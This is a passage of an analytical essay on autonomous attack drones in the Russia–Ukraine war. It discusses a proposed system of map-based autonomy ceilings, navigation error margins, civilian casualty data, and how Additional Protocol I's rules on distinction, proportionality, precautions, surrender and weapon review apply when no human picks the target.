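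According to Carey, David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has suggested going further by turning the checklist of the law of armed conflict into weights that a commander sets and the machine then optimises, with a log of every setting. Responsibility would rest with "the commander who set the weights". A weight is harder to set than a rule, though, because the commander must decide in numbers how much a bystander's life counts against a truck before he has seen either.

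The idea that officers should adjust a weapon's freedom to the situation dates back to at least 2018. In *The Concept of Autonomy and the Changing Character of War*, Birkeland (2018), then a lieutenant colonel in Norway's defence ministry, expected the chain of command to set how certain a weapon must be of its target and how much harm to bystanders it may accept. He expected these settings to change from one phase of a war to the next.

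Carey thinks program selection works for a warship but is not enough for drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself, and has many people aboard for each weapon. A fast attack drone can fly over an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in one sortie, and no single program suits all three. If the commander picks the program that is safe for the village, the drone can't do its job anywhere else. The commander also can't change the program in flight without a radio link, and the lack of a link is the reason for using an autonomous weapon. Carey therefore makes the program depend on where the drone is on the map.

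### Kill boxes, no-fire areas and minefields

Armies already use maps to decide where weapons may fire. US forces use kill boxes, which are areas of ground, and the air above them, where aircraft can attack without arranging each strike with other units. The official definition, which FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part I* (2025) quotes, calls a kill box a "permissive" measure, meaning that it loosens the usual coordination. ALSA (2008), a US military centre that writes shared doctrine for the services, traces kill boxes to the 1991 Gulf War, when aircraft used them to attack enemy ground forces and mobile targets.

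ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022) only outlines the current manual, to which the armed forces restrict access. Outsiders therefore depend on older documents and on enthusiast sites such as FlyAndWire, which is for players of a flight simulator. FlyAndWire's *Kill Boxes Part III* (2025) explains that planners should keep friendly ground troops out of an active box. If troops must be there, planners either draw a no-fire area around them or cancel the box. Other aircraft stay out unless they arrange passage with the box's coordinator.

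FlyAndWire says that setting up a kill box does not automatically give crews the authority to attack. Military Wiki's *Kill box* says it does, but that crews must still positively identify the target, assess the likely damage to anything nearby and follow the rules of engagement. On that account, the box removes some radio calls but leaves the pilot's judgement in place. This weakens the comparison with Carey's maps, because a pilot still looks at the ground in a kill box drawn a little carelessly, while an autonomous drone in a carelessly drawn cell has only its target profile.

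Carey also mentions declared minefields, which are the closer match. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, and the only human judgement about the target went into choosing the place. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. Declaring a minefield protects civilians by telling them where not to walk. A commander can't easily publish a drone map for the same purpose, because it would also show the enemy which roads were safe for trucks. Mines also stay armed after the battle has moved on unless they are built to switch off.

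### Carey's proposal, step by step

1. Certify the weapon. Somebody tests the drone and gives it a rating for each program, such as hunting military trucks on its own. The rating expresses how much confidence the tests justify.
2. Classify the ground. The commander's staff divide the area of operations into cells and give each one a risk class. Carey's low-risk cell contains no civilians and no friendly forces. A cell with a hospital is in a higher class.
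3. Set an autonomy ceiling and an expiry time. The ceiling is the most a weapon may do in that cell without a human decision, and it applies only during a set window, such as 06:00 to 08:00.
4. Load the map. The crew puts the cells, ceilings and times into the drone before launch.
5. Switch by position and clock. The drone changes its own program when it crosses a line or a window opens or closes. If a window expires or the drone crosses a boundary, it can drop to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation.

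The ceiling depends on the weapon as well as the location. In the hospital's cell, Carey would let a drone with a high enough rating choose targets on its own, but would require direct human control of a lower-rated one. The cell is therefore not automatically a no-go zone, though a commander can make it one by setting the ceiling to no attack.

The scheme therefore depends heavily on the ratings, but Carey doesn't say who would award them or what error rate would earn a high one. He concedes that certification will never be perfect. Birkeland explained in 2018 that tests can cover only a small fraction of the choices open to a fully autonomous system, and that testers can't count on it to make the same decision twice. He also worried that an enemy with lower standards would field such weapons first.

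### One flight over three kinds of ground

In this example, a crew 5 km behind the Ukrainian front launches a drone at 06:20 toward a supply road 12 km behind the Russian front. The drone has no radio link and flies at 100 km/h. The times and ceilings are illustrative, but the three kinds of ground come from Carey.

| Time | Ground below | Autonomy ceiling | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
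| 06:23 | Ukrainian platoon's position | No attack | Flies on |
| 06:26 | Inhabited village on the Russian side | A human approves each strike | Flies on, because it can't ask anyone |
| 06:30 | Empty stretch of the supply road | May attack military trucks on its own until 08:00 | Searches and attacks |
| 08:00 | The same stretch | Window closed | Stops attacking |

A drone launched at 07:45 would arrive at about 07:55 and have five minutes to search. One launched at 07:55 would arrive too late to attack anything. The advantage is that the crew doesn't have to send a message in any of these cases, so jamming can't stop a drone from keeping to the line and time limit stored on board.

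The village and the platoon have different ceilings, but both prevent this drone from attacking. It has no link to a human, so it cannot attack where it must ask first.

The flight also raises two problems that Carey doesn't discuss. The first is that the target's position matters more than the drone's, although he writes of the drone crossing a line. A drone over the empty stretch may see a truck parked at the edge of the village, a few hundred metres away in the next cell. The ceiling has to apply where the explosion will happen, so the software must work out the truck's position as well as the drone's. The second is that an FPV drone still in the air at 08:00 may not have enough battery to return, and it is carrying a bomb. The crew would need to choose an empty place for it to come down.

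### How wide the margin must be

A drone can obey a boundary only as well as it knows where it is. If it navigates without satellite signals, small errors add up along the way. Take a drift of 1 percent of the distance flown, which is a convenient assumption rather than a measured figure for any drone in use. After 10 km the drone may be 100 m from where its computer places it. If the explosion can hurt people 20 m away, a drone that must not harm anybody in a village needs a margin of at least

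100 m + 20 m = 120 m

around the no-go zone. A truck near the edge would need slightly more, because the drone can also misjudge the distance to the truck.

Margins quickly reduce the area a drone can use. If a cell is 1 km square and the ceiling is lower on all four sides, a 120 m margin along each edge leaves the drone a central square of 760 m by 760 m, or 58 percent of the cell.

| Distance since the drone last knew its position | Drift at 1% | Margin with 20 m blast | Share of a 1 km² cell left |
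|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 50 m | 70 m | 74% |
| 10 km | 100 m | 120 m | 58% |
| 17 km (the supply road) | 170 m | 190 m | 38% |
| 30 km | 300 m | 320 m | 13% |

These margins are enough only if 1 percent is the worst-case error. The drone will often be further off if 1 percent is the typical error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 m across the boundary, a drone whose computer places it 100 m outside the no-go zone is actually inside it about 16 percent of the time. At 200 m the chance falls to about 2 percent, and at 300 m to about one in 700. A commander who wants to be reasonably sure that the drone is outside the zone needs two or three times the simple margin.

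A truck that moves during the attack needs an even larger margin. In the earlier example of terminal guidance, the truck covered 200 m while the drone flew its last 500 m. The planners can add those 200 m to the margin, which at 10 km would leave 13 percent of the cell, or they can have the drone keep checking the truck's position and break off if the truck crosses the line. Breaking off is clearly better because it restores part of the fifth decision, calling the attack off, though only for this one reason, which was set in advance.

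Carey treats drift as an engineering quantity that testers can measure, and he would refuse to certify a drone for a cell if its uncertainty were larger than the cell could tolerate. This is right but incomplete. A drone that recognises a landmark with its camera can also correct its position, which cuts the accumulated error to near zero. But snow or shelling can change the landmarks, and an enemy who feeds false satellite positions to a drone that trusts them could shift its whole map relative to the ground. Clock error is a much smaller worry, since even a cheap clock is only seconds off after a day.

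### Are there cells with no civilians?

Accurate navigation doesn't help if the cell's risk class is wrong. Carey's low-risk cell has no civilians in it, and UN casualty figures suggest that even the kill zone may not qualify. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 killed and 1,528 injured in 2024, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026).

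The toll rose further in 2026. These drones killed 52 people and injured 222 in February (United Nations, 2026), 66 and 369 in March (United Nations, 2026), 64 and 539 in May (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026*, 2026), and 89 and 588 in June (United Nations, 2026). July was the worst month of the war so far for this weapon, with 111 killed and 710 injured (Frontliner, *The drone sees its target*). The toll was 87 killed and 475 injured in September (UA.News, *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September*, 2026) and 68 and 380 in October (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026*, 2026). Over these seven months, 537 people were killed and 3,283 injured, almost exactly the total for the whole of 2025.

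Nearly all of these drones presumably had human pilots, so the figures don't measure how an autonomy map would perform. They do show that thousands of civilians have been within reach of short-range drones, often while doing ordinary things. Danielle Bell, head of the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, says in its *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that people displaced from these areas describe feeling hunted while shopping for food, walking the dog or working in the yard.

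Those who stay are disproportionately old. People aged 60 and over are a quarter of the population but made up more than 45 percent of the civilians killed near the front in 2025. Others enter the zone to help those who remain. On 25 December 2025 a drone hit a car of volunteers evacuating people from Kostiantynivka, in Donetsk region, and killed one of them. Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports the deaths of a 65-year-old minibus driver in the same town and of a 58-year-old volunteer in a village in Kharkiv region, who died when a drone dropped a munition on a balcony.

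Aid workers and medics are at particular risk from autonomous weapons because they drive. A weapon with a target profile for military trucks may well ignore a woman on a bicycle, but it can much more easily mistake an aid van or an ambulance for a truck.

These cases are mostly on the Ukrainian side of the line, where UN monitors can work. A Ukrainian commander would classify cells on the other side, where much less is known. In October the UN mission verified 12 civilians killed in occupied territory, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90. The mission couldn't check most of the Russian claims because it has no access to the territory.

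Oleshky, a Russian-held front-line town across the Dnipro from the city of Kherson, is the best-documented place on that side. It had about 24,000 residents before the invasion. About 2,000 remain, including about 200 children, according to Ukrainian government estimates in Human Rights Watch's *Civilians Trapped in Occupied Khersonska Region* (2026). UN News' *Thousands trapped in southern Ukraine struggle to survive* (2026) gives a Ukrainian estimate of up to 6,000 people in Oleshky and other front-line communities nearby. One woman told Human Rights Watch that she hid in her home for four months before she got out in May, so a reconnaissance drone could have flown over it every day without finding anyone.

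Medics have also been in the area around Oleshky. The head of the town's exiled administration told The Insider that 20 ambulances were blown up there between October and April, and that three medics died in one attack while bringing generator fuel to a hospital. Human Rights Watch describes a 65-year-old man who stepped on a mine and bled to death over two hours while drones flew overhead and no ambulance could reach him.

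Some cells on an autonomy map surely contain no civilians, such as a field of mines and craters that neither side can cross. The argument for autonomy maps is strong there, but such fields have few trucks to attack. Supply roads are more valuable to attack, but residents and aid workers use them too.

### How fast the map ages

A cell that is empty when somebody checks it can have a family in it an hour later. The chance that at least one civilian has come in since the last check can be estimated as

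chance = 1 − e^(−visits per hour × hours since the check)

if visits happen at random.

| Time since the last check | One visit a day | Four visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2% | 8% |
| 2 hours | 8% | 28% |
| 12 hours | 39% | 86% |

Not every visitor would be killed, because some may leave again or look nothing like a target. Real visits also cluster at times when people think fewer drones are flying. Still, the table shows why a short window is not enough by itself. If a staff officer checks the road at eight in the evening and opens the cell from six to eight the next morning, the information is ten hours old when the window opens and twelve when it closes. The expiry time should be counted from the last check of the ground. Carey gives every boundary a timestamp and an expiry, but he doesn't say how old the information behind it may be.

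Frequent checks take a lot of work, and the backlog of strikes awaiting a decision becomes a backlog of cells. A brigade that holds 10 km of front and wants the Russian side mapped to a depth of 25 km in cells of one square kilometre would have 250 cells. Renewing each every two hours would mean 3,000 decisions a day. At five minutes each, they would take 250 hours, or 25 officers on ten-hour shifts.

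The brigade can shorten the queue by leaving most of the map closed and opening, say, ten cells on the roads it cares about. One officer can then make the 120 decisions a day in ten hours. This is better than approving strikes in 20 seconds each, but it makes the autonomy map much like a handful of kill boxes.

Carey answers that staffs can draw cells at whatever size lets a person review them properly. He adds that AI will probably become better than people at classifying cells in real time, and that armies should then welcome machine-drafted maps as long as humans make the final designation. This brings back automation bias, because an officer who gets 3,000 ready-made cells a day and accepts nearly all of them is in the same position as one who approves a list of targets. Carey himself calls that laundering the machine's judgement. His answer works only if the number of cells stays small.

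### Would a commander classify honestly?

A commander who needs to stop an assault gets more strikes if his staff mark a map cell low-risk than if they mark it "unknown", which rules out strikes by drones without a link. The map can be wrong even if nobody lies, because officers may decide that a village is empty after seeing nobody there for a week.

Carey relies on the record of who drew each boundary and when. After a bad strike, investigators can use it to check whether the cell was correctly classified at the time, whether the weapon's rating was justified, and whether the designation suited the operation. The commander remains responsible for the attack, and it is harder to blame the software when his name is on the map. Investigators now have less to work with, because a linkless drone leaves neither a video nor an operator to question.

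But the investigation starts only if someone learns that the strike was bad, and the drone that made it can't report back, so the army would have to send somebody to look. Ukrainians apparently did so after the reported test of autonomous drones near Bakhmut. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, human operators flew drones into the area afterwards and found that the weapons had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. An army could check its maps in the same way, by flying over randomly chosen cells classed as empty during the window. Even if 100 such flights found no civilians, they would show only that the true share of wrongly classed cells was probably below about 3 percent, and they would miss people hidden indoors.

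The enemy can also exploit accurately mapped no-go zones. If Ukrainian drones never attack in villages, Russian troops have a reason to park their trucks there. Tolokonnikov, a Ukrainian official, told the Kyiv Independent (2026) that Russian troops need Oleshky's residents because their presence keeps Ukrainian forces from attacking actively. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, but the incentive is real. The more strictly an army observes its no-go zones, the more useful they are to the enemy, and the harder it becomes for a commander to keep observing them. Human Rights Watch thinks Ukraine's army may have attacked Oleshky's roads with drones and mined them, though it hasn't determined who was responsible for particular attacks.

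Carey accepts that there will always be a trade-off between civilian risk and military effectiveness, and says "the real work" is drawing accurate designations and updating them during the fighting. He argues that these problems are familiar, since staffs already gather the intelligence the maps would need. That intelligence is hard to gather in Oleshky, where residents are afraid to use their phones because Russian soldiers routinely check them.

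Aviv Bar Zohar, a reserve colonel in the Israeli Air Force, would reject the proposal for a different reason. In Novyny.LIVE's *War is moving into cities*, he argues that a commander must be able to interrupt a mission at any time, and that using a weapon beyond that control is unacceptable. His rule would exclude an autonomous drone without a link, even over an empty field. That seems too strict on open ground, since armies already fire missiles they can't call back. He also doubts that civilians and fighters in cities are separate enough for the usual assumptions to hold. This is a serious objection to Carey, because a cell in a town is rarely empty.

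### Is anyone using such maps?

No armed force is publicly known to use autonomy maps of the kind Carey describes, with ratings, ceilings and expiry times. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reported in August 2026 that Ukraine had no official framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and that its defence ministry's rules prohibited fully autonomous operation. The autonomous attacks that Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut and Hindustan Times described in Zaporizhzhia had at most a geographic limit, and neither account mentions anyone rating the area for risk to civilians. The US manual on kill boxes is restricted, so outsiders couldn't easily tell if American planners had started assigning levels of autonomy to kill boxes.

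The parts of this idea exist separately. Crews load terrain images and coordinates into drones, and the Red Cross has proposed limiting the area and duration of autonomous attacks. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have also shown that they can hold fire in a given place for a given time. On 27 October 2026 they stopped fighting around Oleshky so that aid could go in and residents could leave. The Insider's *Ceasefire takes effect in Russian-occupied Oleshky ahead of planned civilian evacuation* (2026) quotes Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, as saying that the truce applied "in designated areas" from three in the morning, Kyiv time. The Kyiv Independent's *Local ceasefire in besieged Oleshky begins, Ukrainian, Russian officials say* reports that it was supposed to last at least until that Saturday. Meduza's *If this works, it will be the first real ceasefire* (2026) reports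 that Lubinets confirmed two days later that it was holding.

That truce took negotiators from both countries, mediation by the US first lady and an appeal from the Pope, and most of the drones it kept away had human pilots. The UN monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks anywhere in Kherson region while it lasted, though they still recorded casualties from mines.

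## How the law of armed conflict applies when no human picks the target

The truce around Oleshky held because two governments agreed on a place and a time. Elsewhere on the front, both armies still have to follow the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law). Most of its rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol doesn't mention autonomous weapons, but its rules apply to any weapon.

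By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by Additional Protocol I (ICRC, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). Ukraine and Russia are both parties (Articles of War, *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones*, 2023). The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Neither side in this year's war between the United States and Iran is therefore a party, but both still have to follow most of the same rules, because those rules are also customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The ICRC's online casebook treats the two sets of rules as parallel.

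### What each rule needs from the five decisions

The table sets the protocol's main rules against the five decisions in an attack.

| Rule | What the attacker must do | When a pilot can do it | What is missing if the weapon picks the target and has no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Which target, whether to strike | A look at this particular truck |
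| Proportionality (Article 51) | Hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive | Whether to strike | A look at who is near the truck |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Check the target, limit harm, stop if something is wrong | Whether to strike, whether to call it off | Any human check after launch |
| Surrender and wounds (Article 41) | Spare anyone who is out of the fight | Whether to strike, whether to call it off | A person who could recognise him |

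When software makes the last three decisions, the commander has to comply with every rule through the first two, which are where and when to attack and what kind of target to attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), he must be satisfied before launch that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. He must also allow for any change he could reasonably foresee between launch and strike. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if the area, the time and the kinds of target are tightly limited.

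### Distinction on a mixed road

Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC bases much of its argument on the word "nature". A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and will still be one in two hours. A hotel where troops are staying is a military objective only by use, and it stops being one when they leave. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature.

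A purpose-built army truck is fairly similar to a tank in this respect. But soldiers also drive ordinary vans and utility trucks, and the ICRC warns that a target profile meant for those would also match the trucks of fleeing civilians. The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia could have been military objectives only because of how they were used, if at all.

How often a weapon makes this mistake depends as much on the traffic on the road as on the software. As an illustration, a target profile might match 90 percent of military trucks and 5 percent of civilian ones.

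| Trucks on the road in two hours | Military matches | Civilian matches | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 2 civilian | 18 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| 10 military, 10 civilian | 9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2 military, 40 civilian | 1.8 | 2 | 53% |

On the third road, the drone would hit civilian trucks more often than military ones, with the same software and settings as on the first. So a test result alone can't show that a weapon is lawful on a given road. The commander also needs a decent estimate of the traffic there.

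The ICRC would call the launch over the third road an indiscriminate attack, and few lawyers would disagree. But its standard is whether the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, and it gives no threshold. Taken literally, that might rule out a launch over even the first road, where about one match in 180 is civilian, although the law allows human pilots to fly even though they also make mistakes.

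The protocol also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. The same presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. A pilot in doubt can fly closer and look again. Software can handle doubt by attacking only above a certain match score, but the score measures how much the object looks like the profile, so on the third road, a truck with a high score may still be more likely to be civilian than military.

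The legal analysis of a piloted drone differs very little from that of a crewed aircraft, as the Israeli reserve colonel Aviv Bar Zohar argues in Novyny.LIVE. But having a pilot doesn't guarantee distinction between civilians and combatants. *Terrorizing Civilians and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) describes reports that Russian pilots deliberately hunted civilians in Kherson region with FPV drones.

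### Is the attack the launch or the strike?

Most of these rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". That definition is easier to apply to a soldier firing a rifle than to a commander who sends ten drones over a supply road for two hours. The commander's action could count as one attack or ten, and each could begin at launch or when a drone selects a truck.

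The moment an attack begins determines when somebody has to judge proportionality. The protocol prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the attack begins only when the drone picks a truck, no human is present to make that judgement, so either the software makes it or nobody does. If the attack begins at launch, the commander can make the judgement, but he doesn't yet know which truck the drone will hit or who will be beside it.

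The ICRC acknowledges that views differ and proposes a combination, in which each selection and engagement of a target is a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Its main reason is that people must make the legal judgements, and with such a weapon they can make them only before activation. It also points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Article 57 supports this timing too, because it requires attackers to "cancel or suspend" an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which makes sense only if an attack can be under way before anything explodes.

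The number of attacks is more contentious, because some states insist on weighing the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". Suppose eight of the ten drones fly to empty stretches of road and two to stretches that run through a village, where the commander expects each strike to kill two civilians. The whole operation would then be expected to kill four civilians and destroy ten trucks, but each village strike would kill two civilians to destroy one truck. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a truck can justify, but a commander who would refuse the village strikes on their own could get them approved by bundling them with the other eight. Assessing each strike separately, as the ICRC does, prevents this. The protocol already has a similar rule for bombardment, which forbids an attacker from treating several separate targets in a village as one.

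Counting strike by strike can also hide harm. Suppose a commander sends out 100 drones and each has a 2 percent chance of hitting a truck with a civilian next to it. Each strike looks fairly safe, but the chance of at least one such hit is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87 percent,

and on average there will be two. A commander who judged only single strikes could say truthfully that he didn't expect any of them to kill a civilian, though he should have expected the operation to kill some. Nothing in the protocol stops him from doing both sums.

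The military advantage of a strike can also shrink while the drone is in the air. The ICRC notes that the advantage gained by destroying identical objects can vary as the wider battle changes. Destroying ten trucks carrying shells for an assault may bring a large advantage at 06:00 but much less at 07:30 if the assault has already failed. A pilot can learn this by radio, but a drone with no link will still attack the trucks.

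Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who wants new rules, thinks the problem is more basic, because the law treats each attack as the result of one discrete decision, whereas a swarm spreads the decision over many sensors and machines. This is a fair description of swarms that coordinate among themselves, but it is less of a problem for ten separate drones that one officer launched with one profile, because his launch was a discrete decision.

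If Russian troops park trucks in a village to shelter behind its residents, they break the law, since the protocol forbids using civilians to shield military targets. But it also provides that one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties, so a Ukrainian commander must still take those residents into account.

### Precautions when nobody is watching

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the harm would be excessive. Planners can do part of this before launch by checking the road and choosing a quiet hour, but their information gets older after that. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law, says armies can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and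 should confirm what they know about civilians before every attack.

When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A pilot who sees three trucks can pick the one farthest from the houses. A drone that attacks the first match it finds does not make this comparison. A programmer could partly fix this by having the drone search for a few seconds and prefer a truck with no people around it.

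The duty to call off an attack is the hardest to fulfil. An attacker has to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. If a drone has no link, nobody can see what its camera sees, so neither can become apparent to anyone. On a narrow reading, a commander could avoid the duty by choosing a weapon without a link.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which also covers the choice of weapon. If a fibre-optic drone could have reached the road and done the job, the commander needs a good reason for sending one that nobody can stop. He may well have one, since the road may be beyond the cable's reach and the enemy may be jamming every radio link. The word "feasible" allows for such constraints. The law also does not ban weapons simply because nobody can recall them. Cruise missiles are not unlawful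 for that reason, but a person picks their targets before launch. When a drone searches a road for its own target, no person picks the target before launch or can stop the attack afterwards.

### Surrendering to a drone

Article 41 protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or is unconscious or too badly hurt to defend himself. The protection lasts as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Lawyers call such a person hors de combat, or out of the fight. The legal scholar Russell Buchan traces the rule partly to military necessity, because an army gains nothing by killing someone who has already left the fight.

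A Russian soldier alone in a tree line, 10 km from the nearest Ukrainian position, might drop his rifle and raise his hands when a drone comes over the trees.

A pilot who is watching can see a soldier's gesture of surrender. For a long time, lawyers disagreed about whether that was enough, because an aircraft can't take prisoners. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that nobody could surrender to an aircraft. Under the US military's law of war manual, an offer of surrender is still effective only if the other side can feasibly accept it. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) rejects this condition because Article 41 doesn't contain it, and argues that once a soldier has clearly shown he is giving up,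 the enemy has no "offer" to turn down.

In the Articles of War essay, two American majors take a middle position. They think surrender to an aircraft can be effective, depending on the circumstances, and compare a drone pilot to a lone infantryman sent to meet a group of Russians and walk them back. In their view, it doesn't matter whether the drone is armed. Jasutis and colleagues have the better reading of the text, but the two views seldom lead to different results in practice, since a pilot who can see a man with his hands up can nearly always fly on.

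Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme has a procedure for Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. A soldier contacts a hotline and gets directions to a meeting point. When a quadcopter appears, he keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The pilot acknowledges him by moving the drone up and down, and the soldier follows it until he reaches Ukrainian troops. By February 2023, Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 1.2 million enquiries, but its published video confirmed only one surrender. Most of the enquiries can't have come from soldiers about to give up. Jasutis and colleagues also describe drones that fly over Russian positions and play an invitation to surrender through loudspeakers.

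DroneXL (2026), citing an essay by a US general and a lieutenant colonel, reports a later case in which Russian soldiers surrendered to machines. Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked them near Kharkiv with explosive drones and a ground robot, and they surrendered although no Ukrainian soldier had entered the area. People were presumably steering the machines, so somebody could see the surrender, even if only on a screen.

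The soldier in the tree line has no such arrangement, and the attack drone above him may have ten minutes of battery left, too little to escort him for 10 km. For this situation, an air warfare manual that Jasutis and colleagues quote requires a unit to release unharmed any prisoners it can't take to a camp. Commanders may dislike releasing the soldier because he can pick up his rifle again minutes later. Fake surrenders have also killed people. According to Jasutis and colleagues, Sri Lankan soldiers became so wary of suicide bombers among surrendering Tamil Tigers that few would risk taking a prisoner.

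A drone with no link to an operator and a target profile for human beings would attack a soldier even if his hands were up. A programmer could try to add a profile for surrender, but soldiers have no single agreed signal. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a man lowering his rifle may look much like a man raising it. A wounded man may lie still, wave or crawl toward the enemy for help. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of breaking the law. An army that used many of them at once might also break Article 40, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Kokhanovskyy's description of the drones near Bakhmut is close to that kind of fighting.

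Article 41 protects those whom the attacker recognises as out of the fight and also those whom he "should" recognise. An army that sends a drone with nobody watching its camera, and no software that can tell who is out of the fight, has ensured that it will never recognise anyone. Defenders of autonomous weapons reasonably reply that nobody can surrender to an artillery shell either, and artillery is lawful. But an artillery crew usually fires at a position without seeing the men in it, while a drone that hunts people points a camera at one man and picks him. Soldiers also have less and less infantry nearby to surrender to instead.

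A drone that targets only trucks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a driver climbs out with his hands up and stands beside his truck, the explosion still kills him, even though he isn't the target. Jasutis and colleagues accept that attacks on other targets may lawfully kill surrendered soldiers if the harm isn't excessive, although the protocol's wording on proportionality mentions only civilians.

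With one operator and ten drones, the answer depends on how long requests wait. In the earlier example, the operator opened a request after 40 seconds on average, but a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. If the operator sees a still image taken when the software flagged the soldier, he may approve a strike on someone who has since dropped his rifle. Live video would mostly solve this, as long as the link held.

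### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers disagree about whether this duty also binds states outside the protocol. Reviewers rely mostly on test results and the weapon's intended use. Among other things, they check whether the weapon can hit a specific military target and whether its user can limit its effects. A weapon that fails either requirement in normal use is indiscriminate by nature, so no army may use it anywhere.

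That works well for a shell, because the shell an army fires next year is the same as the one it tested. But Drake reports drone software updates every six to 12 weeks, which would mean four to nine new versions a year. By a common statistical rule, a version must pass about 300 trials in a row without an error before testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. Testing every version to that standard would take 1,200 to 2,700 trials a year, and a three-month review would usually end after the army had replaced the version under review.

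Testers can save a great deal of work by running each new version on recorded video, which would catch many errors, but only in conditions that somebody has already filmed. A crew can also change the weapon without changing its code. If the crew loads a target profile for vans into a drone that reviewers cleared for tanks, the drone legally becomes a different weapon.

Software that keeps learning after launch is even harder to review, because no reviewer can have tested the version that makes the strike. The ICRC considers weapons whose behaviour can change in this way likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and it has similar concerns about complex swarms. The objection is strong but doesn't cover every weapon that uses machine learning, because an army can train the software beforehand and freeze it before a mission. Ukrainian specialists' accounts of the code in the Russian Molniyas suggest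 that it had learned its targets in advance.

Frozen software can still be a black box, and the ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently "understand, predict or explain". Prediction matters under the protocol because people can't limit effects they can't predict. The case for requiring an explanation is weaker, because the protocol's text contains no duty to explain and a tester can know that a network mistakes one ambulance in 500 for an army truck without knowing why. Explanations would still help investigators afterwards and help engineers guess where the software will fail next.

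### Who answers for a bad strike

The operator is the easiest person to identify but often the hardest to hold criminally responsible. An operator who knowingly approves a strike on an aid van commits a war crime, but one who honestly mistakes the van for an army truck generally doesn't, because international criminal law requires intent and knowledge.

Article 57 applies directly to a commander who decides on an attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, he is also responsible for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or had reason to know about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine covers the crew that programmed the drone but not the drone itself, because a machine is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime.

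The state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and the protocol makes it liable to pay compensation for violations. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone intended harm, but they do have to establish what happened and find a court or government willing to take up the claim.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that this system leaves an accountability gap. Criminal law, he writes, requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose drone unforeseeably kills someone while nobody is watching. He adds that the latest draft rules from government experts assign no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. Zampaglione and Castro also see an accountability gap and attribute part of it to emergent behaviour, in which the parts of a complex system may interact in ways nobody programmed.

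Michael Carey's essay for the Lieber Institute takes the usual position that a commander who uses an autonomous system "is employing a weapon", so the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution stay with the commander and his state. Carey adds that responsibility requires a decision the commander actually made, and one purpose of his map of autonomy ceilings is to ensure there is such a decision.

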